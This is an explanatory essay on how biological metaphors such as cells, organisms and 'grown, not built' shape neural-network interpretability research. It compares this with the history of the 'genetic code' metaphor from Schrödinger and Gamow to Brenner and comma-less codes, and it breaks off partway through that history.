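# How biological metaphors shape research on the inner workings of neural networks

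## What a scientific metaphor does, and the terms needed to follow the case

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program performs well. Engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the network answers as it does. Interpretability researchers often borrow words from biology, and speak of a network's cells, anatomy, development and evolution. In the middle of the twentieth century, molecular biologists borrowed in the opposite direction and described heredity with the words "code", "program" and "information". Historians and philosophers have since studied how using these words affected biological research, and the same question applies to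 interpretability's use of biological terms.

*Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* (Camp, 2020) describes two older, one-sided views of metaphor in science. One celebrates metaphor for revealing nature's secrets, and the other dismisses it as decoration at best and self-confirming pseudo-science at worst. Neither view helps much with a particular case, where some of the borrowed words may be useful and others not.

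### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a more precise way to analyze analogies. She compared two fields side by side in a table. Philosophers now call the field the words come from the source, and the field they are applied to the target. In her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, the source is the Earth, the target is the Moon, and the question is whether people live on the Moon. Both bodies are spherical, and known similarities like this make up the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere while the Moon has none. The Earth also has human beings, and whether the Moon has them is the open question. Hesse called such untested properties the neutral analogy.

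The strength of an analogy depends on how the properties within each column are related, as well as on how many similarities there are. People need air, so the Moon's lack of an atmosphere is strong evidence against people living there, while its Earth-like shape is almost no evidence for it. Hesse therefore set three conditions for a good argument from analogy: some of the similarities must be observable, the properties of the source must be causally related, and no essential property of the source may be among the known differences.

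The neutral part of a comparison is the most useful for research. A physicist who likens gas molecules to billiard balls knows that both have mass and that only the balls have colour, so neither fact gives her anything to investigate. But she would have to find out whether molecules have the same scattering cross-section as the balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives this example and credits neutral analogies with raising questions and suggesting new hypotheses.

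Sound and light make a fuller case. Suppose that a physicist in about 1800 suspects that light, like sound, is a wave.

| Part of the analogy | Sound (source) | Light (target) | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Echoes from a wall | Reflects from a mirror | |
| Positive | Varies in loudness and pitch | Varies in brightness and colour | |
| Negative | Dies away when a pump removes the air | Crosses the emptied vessel | |
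| Neutral | Two sounds can cancel each other | Not known | Two beams can cancel |
| Neutral | Travels through a material medium | Not known | Light needs no medium |

Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist, took up the question of cancellation and within a few years had produced dark bands where two beams of light overlapped. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, recounts that physicists also gave light a medium, the ether, because sound travels in air and water waves travel in water. That idea fared poorly after Einstein introduced relativity theory. On the evidence available in 1800, the questions of cancellation and the medium had looked equally promising. Norton argues that a general warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped, since this one seemed strong until new facts came in. Requiring a causal connection would not have exposed the problem either, because a wave and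 its medium are causally connected. The neutral analogy therefore supplies questions to investigate, but good answers to some of them don't guarantee a good answer to the next.

Some analogies organise research for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls this their programmatic role and gives the example of spectral lines, the separate colours of light that a substance gives off or absorbs. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like resonating tuning forks, so they searched the spectra for groups of lines with the frequency pattern of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. The analogy had limited the search, but it had also given physicists definite expectations, which made surprises easier to notice. Worse, an unproductive analogy can become entrenched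 when researchers, in the words of the historian Nancy Stepan, "construct… data that conform to it".

### Metaphors that a theory cannot yet do without

Teachers tell beginners that electricity is like water flowing through pipes, an example used in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993). An engineer who knows the equations of a circuit can drop the comparison without losing anything. In *Metaphor and theory change* (1993, first published in 1979), the philosopher Richard Boyd called other metaphors theory-constitutive, meaning that scientists have, at least for a time, no other words in which to state their claim. His main example was cognitive psychology, where he believed researchers had no literal paraphrase for their descriptions of the brain as a computer and thought as information processing.

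He built on the work of Max Black, who denied that a metaphor is shorthand for a definite list of likenesses. This vagueness is useful because scientists can start to investigate a thing before they know which likenesses matter. It also carries the risk that a new term will refer to nothing, as Cummiskey (1992) explains in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*. If researchers find something roughly like what the metaphor implies, the term refers to that thing, even if its inventors were wrong about much else. If they find nothing of the kind, the term is empty. Cummiskey's standard case is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once supposed burning bodies to release. The effects of oxygen led chemists to coin the word, but it would be odd to conclude that "phlogiston" had meant oxygen all along. A theory-constitutive metaphor can therefore fail more thoroughly than a teacher's comparison,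 because it may refer to nothing.

Boyd held that good scientific terms cut the world "at its joints". Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, replied that a different language might have located different joints. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection about neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They criticise the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints" because it assumes that a network has one natural division into parts, regardless of what the researcher wants to explain.

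Black compared a metaphor to a piece of smoked glass with a few clear lines on it. Somebody who looks at the night sky through the glass sees only the stars that fall on the lines. In Camp's more literal account, a metaphor is one kind of frame. A frame supplies a taxonomy, which divides the subject into things worth telling apart. It also makes some properties prominent, so that people notice and remember them, and some central, so that people use them to explain the others. A property can be prominent without being central. One biologist may notice white patches on a species of fox and attribute them to a chance mutation. Another may connect them with the hormonal changes that go with tameness, which makes the patches part of an explanation. These distinctions matter for the history that follows because a metaphor might change what researchers look at without changing their explanations,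 or the reverse.

### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple rule, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the activation is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Neurons form layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. The word "neuron" is itself an old metaphor from biology, and a loose one, since a nerve cell fires in pulses over time and an artificial neuron holds a single number.

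Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones, run the network on examples and measure its error as one number, the loss. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and the training program moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The size of each step depends on η, a small number that the engineers set. After a vast number of steps the network predicts well, but nothing in this procedure, called gradient descent, favours an arrangement of weights that people can understand.

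Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its parts are arranged. Williams and colleagues connect this work to what philosophers of science call a mechanism, a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon in question. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one concept. Researchers haven't generally agreed on a stricter definition, and Williams and colleagues point out that the word sometimes refers to a thing inside the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that carries out one step or task. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

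According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. The activations of two neurons, which may be positive or negative, can be drawn on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Three concepts can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. When two concepts are present together at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if concepts seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions, one for each neuron, has room for far more *nearly* perpendicular directions than there are neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so it looks polysemantic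 when examined alone.

### DNA, RNA and protein

DNA is a long chain molecule whose links each carry one of four chemical groups called bases (adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine). To make a protein, a cell first builds a matching chain of RNA, a related molecule with uracil in place of thymine. This step is called transcription. In the next step, translation, a particle called the ribosome moves along the RNA three bases at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, either specifies one of twenty amino acids, the small molecules that make up proteins, or marks the end of the chain. The ribosome adds each specified amino acid to the growing chain. Four bases in groups of three give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, so most amino acids have more than one. The finished chain folds into a protein, and proteins do most of the cell's chemical work.

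"Transcription" and "translation" are among the many terms that molecular biology has borrowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) lists proofreading, redundancy, DNA libraries, genetic editing, the genetic code and the genetic program as standard terms among molecular biologists. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take them literally.

### The reversal, and six routes of influence

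Biologists described organisms in terms of machines, and interpretability researchers do the reverse. This makes the comparison between the two fields interesting but imperfect. Engineers had designed the codes and computers from which biologists borrowed, so the source of the metaphor was well understood and the cell was the unknown. In interpretability, the source is living things, which biologists understand only in part, and the target is a network that researchers can inspect more fully than any animal. They can read every weight, run the network again from exactly the same state and change one activation at will. This difference between networks and animals is a large negative analogy that everyone knows about from the start.

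Two fields can also borrow metaphors from each other. A researcher who compares part of a neural network to a gene is borrowing from biology, which had already compared genes to parts of a computer program. If the comparison seems to fit, some of the fit may come from that earlier borrowing and have little to do with any similarity between cells and networks.

New words and new research often appear together, but that does not show that the words caused the research. To show that, a historian has to find a question, an experiment or a conclusion that scientists drew from the metaphor's source and would not have got from the rest of their knowledge. There are six places to look, and each has an example in an older science.

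- The problem that researchers set themselves. Physicists who thought of light as a wave in a medium had to ask what the medium consisted of.
- The form of explanation that they accept. With atoms as tuning forks, explaining a spectrum meant finding the oscillator.
- The unit into which they divide their object. This is Camp's taxonomy, and the quarrel over joints is a quarrel about it.
- The experiment that they think of doing, such as the search for harmonic patterns among spectral lines.
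- The story of origins, an account of how the object came to be as it is. Camp cites two rival theories of early human tool use. One puts men's hunting at the centre and the other women's gathering, and from much the same facts they arrive at different chronologies and different causes.
- The wording of results. To Galileo the low plains of the Moon resembled seas, and astronomers named them accordingly. There is no water in them, and they are still called seas on the maps.

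## How networks came to be described as organisms

The organism framing extends the older "neuron" metaphor to the whole network, treating it as a living thing whose parts are cells, tissues, organs or genes. Several interpretability researchers who write this way have explained why, and their reasons differ despite the shared vocabulary.

### Cell theory as a precedent

*Zoom In* (2020) describes what Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, found inside InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It opens with the history of the microscope, which let people see cells and led to cellular biology. X-ray crystallography later did much the same for DNA and molecular biology. They thought each advance had changed what scientists studied, as well as making their work more precise, and wrote that cellular biology "isn't just more careful zoology". They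 wondered whether pictures of what single artificial neurons respond to had brought research on neural networks to a similar, if more modest, turning point.

For a founding statement they looked to Theodor Schwann, a German physiologist who published an early cell theory in 1839. In the summary they reproduce, Schwann made three claims. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things. It exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms. And cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third "turned out to be horribly wrong", since cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may be false, and they offered three of their own:

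1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The authors call this universality.

The authors meant these both as empirical claims about networks and as advice on how to think about them. Their list roughly parallels Schwann's, since each moves from a unit to what it builds to how it forms, although they do not draw that comparison themselves. Schwann's claims serve as a precedent, in which a partly mistaken statement helped start a successful science, but they are not evidence for the claims about networks. The precedent was also chosen with hindsight, and other bold claims, such as those of the chemists who believed in phlogiston, turned out to be wrong. The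 authors acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal.

"Zoom In" uses biology to explain why universality matters, that is, whether different networks learn the same features. The paper had introduced circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning", and it asks readers to imagine a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on cells in general and study a few important species. If networks had little in common, interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society, and hope that these stop changing every year. The question of universality did not come from the metaphor, since other researchers had already asked it, but the comparison with cells showed how much of the research programme depended on the answer.

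Interpretability researchers disagreed about how to judge one another's work. Some wanted a benchmark, a standard test that gives each method a score, and others wanted to measure whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed the standards of natural science and described the network as an object of investigation "perhaps similar to an organism in biology". By those standards, claims about a network should be falsifiable, and somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

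Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, each at its own angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Three used classic methods from the neuroscience of vision, such as rotating an image and recording how the response changes. For another, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how the circuit worked, and the copy behaved much like the original. This is good evidence about curve detectors, but its strength doesn't depend on any likeness between a network and an organism, because an engineer could test an account of an unfamiliar circuit board in the same way.

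The essay's notes on who did what also help show whether a metaphor led to a discovery. The OpenAI group borrowed the word "motif" from systems biology, where it means a wiring pattern that recurs in many biological networks. According to the notes, Gabriel Goh discovered the first of what the group now calls motifs, and Nick Cammarata, who took up the work after him, introduced the connection to systems biology. The first discovery therefore seems to have come before the borrowed name, though the name may still have encouraged the group to look for more.

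Olah and colleagues closed by returning to the microscope. They wrote that it languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Some interpretability researchers, they had noticed, worried that others saw their work as too qualitative to be scientific, and they replied that the discovery of cells, which changed the world, was also a qualitative result.

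### A network as brain, body, genome and ecosystem

A year and a half later, Olah (2021) collected many more comparisons in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, which he labelled a rough note. He thought that physics analogies encourage researchers to look at the big picture, while biology analogies draw them towards internal detail.

| The network as | Its parts as | What the comparison suggests | Olah's reservation |
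|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Artificial neurons as nerve cells | Networks contain things that neuroscientists had already found in brains | Interpretability researchers can read all the weights |
| Organism | Weights as the body, weight patterns as tissues, specialised regions as brain regions or organs, features and circuits as tiny veins | Describe and compare structures, as early anatomists did | The field lacks organising principles |
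| Organism | Weights as DNA, repeated use of the same weights as body segments | Repetition lets a short description produce a complex structure | People usually design the repetition in networks, while evolution found it in animals |
| Transcription network, in which genes switch one another on and off | Neurons as genes | Look for recurring wiring patterns | Many of the biologists' methods assume few connections, and networks have many |
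| (none given) | Neurons as genes with several unrelated effects | Polysemantic neurons may resemble such genes | Only "possibly" useful |
| Organism under evolution | Features as genes | Features compete to contribute to a low loss | Low confidence in the example |
| Ecosystem | Features as species | Features compete for niches, and larger networks may hold a greater variety | A different analogy may turn out to be better |

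He also compared the appearance of the same feature in separate networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same trait. He warned that most of the analogies were "very speculative and exploratory", wrote that he might not stand by them after more thought, and described himself as a lay person in biology whose section on evolution relied heavily on popular books. He took the comparison with the brain most seriously. He had once considered it superficial, but changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things that neuroscientists had found first. Their latest example was a set of neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, that matched a famous result about the human brain.

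The metaphors in this list compare a feature to a vein, a gene or a species, and the weights to either a body or the DNA that specifies one. These comparisons lead to different research. A researcher who thinks of the weights as a body will dissect them, while one who thinks of them as DNA will ask what they build and how.

Neither the genetic nor the ecosystem mapping fully fits a case that Olah describes, in which several neurons start to detect the same thing early in training, then one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. On the genetic mapping, the winning neuron resembles a gene that outcompetes its variants. But genes compete across a population of organisms that reproduce, and a training run has one network with no offspring. The ecosystem mapping avoids this problem, because one species can displace another within a single habitat, but it has a problem that the genetic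 mapping avoids. Gradient descent adjusts every part of the network to lower one loss, while no comparable process adjusts all the species in a forest toward a single objective.

Combining the mappings would not help, because Hesse requires the source's properties to be causally related. A researcher who takes inheritance from genes and niches from species no longer has a single source in which the two ideas are connected. Biology is also so large a subject that almost any finding about a network will resemble something in it, so a resemblance found after the fact is weak evidence that networks are like living things.

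Individual analogies can still fail, and Olah described one case where he could not find any that worked. Vision networks often contain features that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, and in some of the largest networks these seem to split into several more specialised features. He considered three biological comparisons. A family tree of species has the right branching shape but does not explain why network size matters. A larger ecosystem might have more niches, but he doubted this was generally true in biology. When an organism's whole genome doubles, the spare copies of genes are free to change, but training includes no such event.

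A researcher who uses several analogies may be less likely to take any one of them literally. Using many analogies does little harm in a notebook of ideas, but it does more when later writers speak of "biology" or "an organism" without saying which comparison they mean.

### A philosophical defence and a title

Kästner and Crook (2024), two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, turned the comparison into a general recommendation in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They objected that most research on explaining AI produces separate tools for separate situations. A tool may show which part of an input mattered most to one decision without showing how the system works as a whole.

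If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label shows that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, and this finding made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

Kästner and Crook start from the premise that sufficiently complex AI systems are "best investigated and explained through the same lens as biological organisms". This means using strategies that they attribute to the life sciences. Researchers divide what a system does into simpler functions (decomposition) and assign each function to a part that might carry it out (localisation). They then test this account by changing the parts and checking whether the results agree with it, or by rebuilding the system from it (recomposition). The philosophers' main example was the curve detector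 in InceptionV1, whose circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Researchers had built a copy of it by hand, which Kästner and Crook regarded as a severe test because a false account would probably have failed it.

Kästner and Crook answer six objections, two of them aimed at the analogy itself. One objection is that biologists do not understand living systems either, least of all the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are far easier to inspect and experiment on than brains, and that researchers can choose to build networks that are easier to study. This is a persuasive reason to expect progress, but it rests entirely on the negative analogy, meaning the ways networks differ from living systems.

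Another critic might object that networks do not divide into parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook grant that functions need not correspond to neurons or layers. They hold that decomposability is a matter of degree, that the evidence so far is encouraging, and that the only way to find out how far a particular network can be decomposed is to make a serious attempt.

The biological framing appeared in a paper's title in March 2025, when a team at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a long study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The introduction justifies the framing by comparing training with evolution, since both produce things that are difficult to study. The basic principles of evolution are simple, but the mechanisms it has produced are spectacularly intricate. Similarly, people design simple training algorithms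 for language models, and the resulting mechanisms appear to be quite complex.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" hypothesises that features are the basic units of computation inside models, just as cells are the building blocks of living things. A note warns against taking this comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". The paper also compares its attribution graphs, which map the connections between features, to a wiring diagram of the brain. Its stated goal, however, is to "reverse engineer" the model, a phrase from engineering.

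Lindsey and colleagues also compared their method to a microscope. They thought the best way to judge it was by qualitative investigations like theirs, just as the discoveries a microscope makes possible show how useful it is. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. But a biologist can also check a microscope against objects whose structure is already known, and a collection of successful cases does not replace that check. The team did test its explanations by changing activations in the original model and observing the output, and those experiments are stronger evidence than the microscope comparison.

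### From the laboratory to the headlines

By 2025, researchers were comparing language models to living things to explain to the public why the models are hard to understand. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, published that April, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compared a language model to a tomato plant. A gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works. The article described research on these models as more like gardening than engineering.

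The fullest press account, Will Douglas Heaven's "The new biologists", appeared in January 2026 in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. Heaven wrote that researchers study language models as if they were doing biology or neuroscience on vast living creatures. He cited Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the *Biology* paper, as saying that such models are "grown—or evolved" rather than built. Heaven compared this to making a tree grow in a certain shape, since a person can steer the growth but can't control the path of each branch. Batson described the research to him as "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics".

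Batson also used a comparison from outside biology. Anthropic had found that Claude seemed to use one mechanism to state that bananas are yellow and another to judge whether the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. To explain how a model could contradict itself, Batson compared it to a book that praises pizza on page five and pasta on page seventeen. It would be silly to ask what the book really thinks. An organism would have been a poor comparison here, because people expect an animal to act as one individual, and the finding suggested that a model might not.

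In the same article, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was less confident. He said of the hope of fully explaining these models, "I don't think it has gone super well", though he thought partial understanding had many uses.

Other outlets then retold the story. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* kept the "as if" in a caption but dropped it from the headline, so people who read only the headline met a claim that no researcher in Heaven's article had made. It also added its own comparison between Anthropic's sparse autoencoders and organoids, which are miniature organs that biologists grow from living cells in the laboratory. The comparison is weak, because a sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living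 organisms* kept the qualification in its title.

### Grown, not built, therefore biology

The tomato plant, the tree and the comparison with evolution all suggest the same argument. An online review of Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* came close to stating it. The reviewer found the word "biology" apt because the study was less like analysing human-designed logic than like exploring an organism that had "grown". The argument follows, step by step.

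1. Nobody designs the internal arrangement of a trained network. Engineers set the conditions, and an automatic procedure does the rest.
2. Knowledge of the conditions and the procedure therefore does not tell anyone how the finished network works.
3. Living things also have intricate insides that nobody designed, and a simple process produced them.
4. Biologists have learned how living things work by observing them, dissecting them and experimenting on them.
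5. Researchers should therefore study networks as biologists study organisms.

The first premise is only partly true. Engineers decide how many layers and neurons a network has, how they connect and what the training rewards. They also design networks like InceptionV1 to apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a curve detector works anywhere in it. Dan Mossing told MIT Technology Review that his team at OpenAI was working on a language model whose training would force it to develop simpler structures, though with a loss of efficiency. How much of a network's inside is "grown" therefore depends partly on how much efficiency its makers are willing to give up.

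The second premise holds up better. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott distinguishes two gaps in understanding that it covers. Engineers know that they are training a model to predict words, but they can't say in advance which other abilities it will acquire, or why. They can also read the model's weights without being able to explain its behaviour. Trott likes that the metaphor conveys that people can make something they don't fully understand, but he thinks it leaves out what they don't understand. He concludes that a plain sentence about the two gaps would convey this nearly as well.

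He also imagines a machine of cogs and levers, which its builders adjust until it emits the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input. Unexpectedly, the machine also learns to drive. Its builders do not know why this happened or which cogs are responsible, and they would have to experiment to find out. The first two premises apply to this machine as they do to a language model, so they justify empirical study with or without a comparison to organisms. Kästner and Crook themselves trace the idea that parts of computer science are an empirical science back at least to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1976.

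People have also drawn different conclusions from comparing networks to living things. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, reports a November 2026 talk by the physicist Barak Shoshany, whose slides described modern AI systems as trained, or "grown", and not programmed. Shoshany treated this as a reason for alarm, arguing that people have a very limited understanding of what a network learns and that testing alone cannot guarantee that it has acquired the desired goals. Henry replied that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, yet nobody would call the worm a black box. He used the example to argue that incomplete understanding is ordinary in a young science.

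The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that researchers should observe and experiment as biologists do, which the premises support. Or it may mean that they should expect to find cell-like units, parts with their own functions, and natural places to divide the whole, as biologists did. The premises do not support this second reading, as a very small model can show.

A system that nobody designed can work perfectly without dividing into parts that each have a function. Suppose a model predicts a number *y* from two inputs by calculating *a* × *x*₁ + *b* × *x*₂. In the training data, the two inputs are always equal and *y* is always four times either of them, so any weights that add up to 4 are perfect. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If they start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, they finish at 2.5 and 1.5. If they start at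 0 and 3, they finish at 0.5 and 3.5. Nobody designed either pair of weights, and both give exactly the same predictions on such data. But *a* has no separate function, and its final value depends on where the weights started.

Large networks are far more complicated, and some of the findings that Quanta Magazine describes suggest that they can be hard to divide too. Researchers have found many independent groups of components doing the same thing. They have switched off one part and seen others take over its work. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by editing a different place. Living things have backup systems as well, so these findings don't show that networks are unlike organisms. But they do show that knowing how a network came about will not tell anyone where its parts begin and end. In InceptionV1,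 the evidence for a curve-detecting circuit came from the experiments and the handmade copy, and it doesn't depend on the idea that networks grow.

Defenders of the framing can answer the charge that they mistake a network for a living thing by saying that they only ever claimed a likeness of method. Kästner and Crook say in a footnote that "the similarity we wish to evoke holds at the level of research strategies". Researchers who use these strategies do still expect something of the network, because localising a function makes sense only if some part or pattern in the network performs it. Kästner and Crook treat whether this is so as a question to be settled separately for each network.

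The reply that the similarity is one of method is a weaker defense of the research papers, because they also make claims about what a network consists of. Olah and colleagues offered "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" partly as an empirical claim, and Lindsey and colleagues introduced their hypothesis about units of computation with the words "just as cells". They labelled these statements speculative or not quite literal, but a similarity between the methods of biology and neural network research cannot show that the statements are true.

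## "Genetic code": how a metaphor set the problem

Interpretability researchers can't yet know which of their borrowed terms will fit neural networks. The "genetic code" metaphor is easier to judge because biologists worked out the code between 1961 and 1966, so anyone can compare the earlier guesses with the answer.

### From "code-script" to the coding problem

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote of a "code-script" in the genes in his 1944 book *What is Life?*, nine years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He meant that a mind able to follow every cause could predict the organism from its genes, given suitable conditions for the fertilised egg. In *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) calls this a very weak sense of the term. He adds that Schrödinger later made clear he was thinking of systems that combine a few elements in many ways, as Morse code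 does.

Biochemists were working on the narrower problem of how a cell puts a protein's amino acids in the right order. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) describes two kinds of answer they had proposed by 1953. In one, each kind of neighbouring pair was joined by a different enzyme, a protein that speeds up chemical reactions in cells. In the other, the amino acids lined up on an existing molecule, called a template, before they joined. The first answer risked being circular, since enzymes are proteins too and their own amino acids must also be put in order.

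James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in 1953. In their model the bases can appear in any order along the DNA chain, so DNA might be the template for proteins. The cosmologist George Gamow took up this possibility at once. In a letter that October he compared DNA to a long number written with four digits and a protein to a long word in a twenty-letter alphabet, and wondered how the number could determine the word. This was a much smaller question than Schrödinger's, because it left out the organism and concerned only how a sequence of four kinds of unit can determine a sequence of twenty kinds. Molecular biologists came to call it the coding problem.

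Stegmann notes that Watson and Crick drew up the list of twenty amino acids when they received Gamow's manuscript. They had to compile it from information that the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* describes as dispersed and confused. This is one of the clearer cases in which the comparison with writing prompted research. Although a chemist can study proteins for years without a complete list of their parts, nobody can work out a cipher without knowing how many letters it has.

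### Gamow's diamonds and the magic number

Gamow published his own solution in *Possible relation between deoxyribonucleic acid and protein structures* (1954). He proposed that amino acids settle into diamond-shaped holes along the double helix, each into a hole that fits it. Two opposite corners of a diamond hold a base pair, either adenine with thymine or cytosine with guanine. The other two corners hold one base from the step above and one from the step below. If turning a diamond over makes no difference, the order of the bases at opposite corners does not matter. That leaves two possible base pairs and ten combinations for the other two corners (four with the same base twice and six with different bases), which makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of diamond.

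The South African biologist Sydney Brenner began working on the code in 1954. In *Overlapping triplet code*, an interview recorded forty years later, he recalled the feeling that "the magic number had been reached". The proposal was also precise enough to disprove. Neighbouring diamonds shared bases, so each amino acid limited which could come next, and Crick showed that the scheme could not produce the protein sequences that biochemists already knew.

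Crick still valued Gamow's scheme. He later said it was important because it was an abstract theory of coding, without a lot of unnecessary chemical detail. He made it more abstract by dropping the holes and keeping only the overlapping groups of three bases. Anyone could now invent a rival scheme by changing the rule that linked bases to amino acids, and between 1953 and 1958 Crick, Gamow and others invented more than a dozen.

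Many of these ideas circulated in the RNA Tie Club, which Gamow founded with twenty members, one for each amino acid. Crick used the club to try out drafts. In January 1955 he sent the members a note in which he doubted that DNA or RNA could form twenty holes with shapes different enough to fit the twenty amino acids. He suggested instead that small adaptor molecules carry the amino acids. Each adaptor would hold an amino acid at one end and have bases at the other that pair with matching bases on the template. Experiments soon confirmed this, and biologists now call the adaptors transfer RNA. The adaptor idea drew as much on chemistry as on codes, and it lasted far longer than the numerical schemes.

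Other work took the comparison with ciphers literally. Gamow's collaborator Martynas Yčas wrote up "Various Decoding Attempts" in 1954, and two years later Gamow and Yčas contributed to a symposium paper on the "cryptographic approach" to protein synthesis. They were worse off than a codebreaker, who usually has plenty of enciphered text and wants the plain message. They had no enciphered text, because nobody could yet read the order of bases in DNA. They had only a little of the plain message, namely the sequence of insulin and fragments of other proteins, some only two or three amino acids long.

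### Brenner's argument against overlapping codes

Refuting the diamond code did not rule out other overlapping codes, since a theorist could always assign the triplets to amino acids differently. In the Web of Stories interview, Brenner recalled a computer specialist's estimate that testing every possible assignment would have required a computer about a million times more powerful than any available, running since the last days of Rome.

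Brenner found a way to reject all the overlapping codes at once. In these codes, each triplet shares two bases with the next. In the string ACGU, for example, the first amino acid depends on ACG and the second on CGU, so four bases determine two amino acids. There are 256 strings of four bases (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) but 400 ordered pairs of amino acids (20 × 20), so at least 144 pairs could never occur side by side in any protein. Biochemists had not sequenced enough protein to see whether all 400 pairs exist, but Brenner judged statistically that the pairs they had found were unlikely to come from such a restricted set.

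Brenner's 1957 proof replaced this estimate with a count. In an overlapping code, only CGA, CGC, CGG and CGU can come after ACG, so every triplet has at most four possible successors. An amino acid that has been found followed by nine different ones must therefore have at least three triplets, because two allow only eight successors. Brenner worked out the minimum for each amino acid from the known sequences, and the total exceeded 64, the number of triplets that exist. He pooled sequences from different species, so he had to assume that all organisms use the same code, but he did not need to know how bases and amino acids interact. The abstract approach worked here, allowing him to rule out a very large class of possible mechanisms with some protein fragments and arithmetic.

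### A code without commas

If triplets don't overlap, a cell needs a way to locate where each one begins. English sentences have spaces between the words, but DNA has no obvious equivalent. Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two solutions in *Comma-less Codes*, a note to the Tie Club that they developed into a journal article in 1957. The amino acids might attach in order from one end, each waiting until the one before it was in position. Or the choice of triplets might itself make mistakes impossible. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, and they worked out the second.

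In "Codes Without Commas", Crick, Griffith and Orgel assumed that some triplets specify an amino acid ("sense") and others specify nothing ("nonsense"). In a correctly written message, every triplet in the right position is sense, and any triplet that overlaps two of these is nonsense. They also assumed that amino acids can follow one another in any order. These assumptions are enough to obtain the number twenty.

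1. There are 64 triplets.
2. UUU cannot make sense. A protein with two copies of its amino acid in a row would need the string UUUUUU, and the second, third and fourth bases of that string also read UUU. AAA, CCC and GGG fail in the same way, which leaves 60 triplets.
3. These 60 fall into groups of three, because moving the first base to the end turns ACG into CGA, then GAC, then ACG again. There are 60 ÷ 3 = 20 groups.
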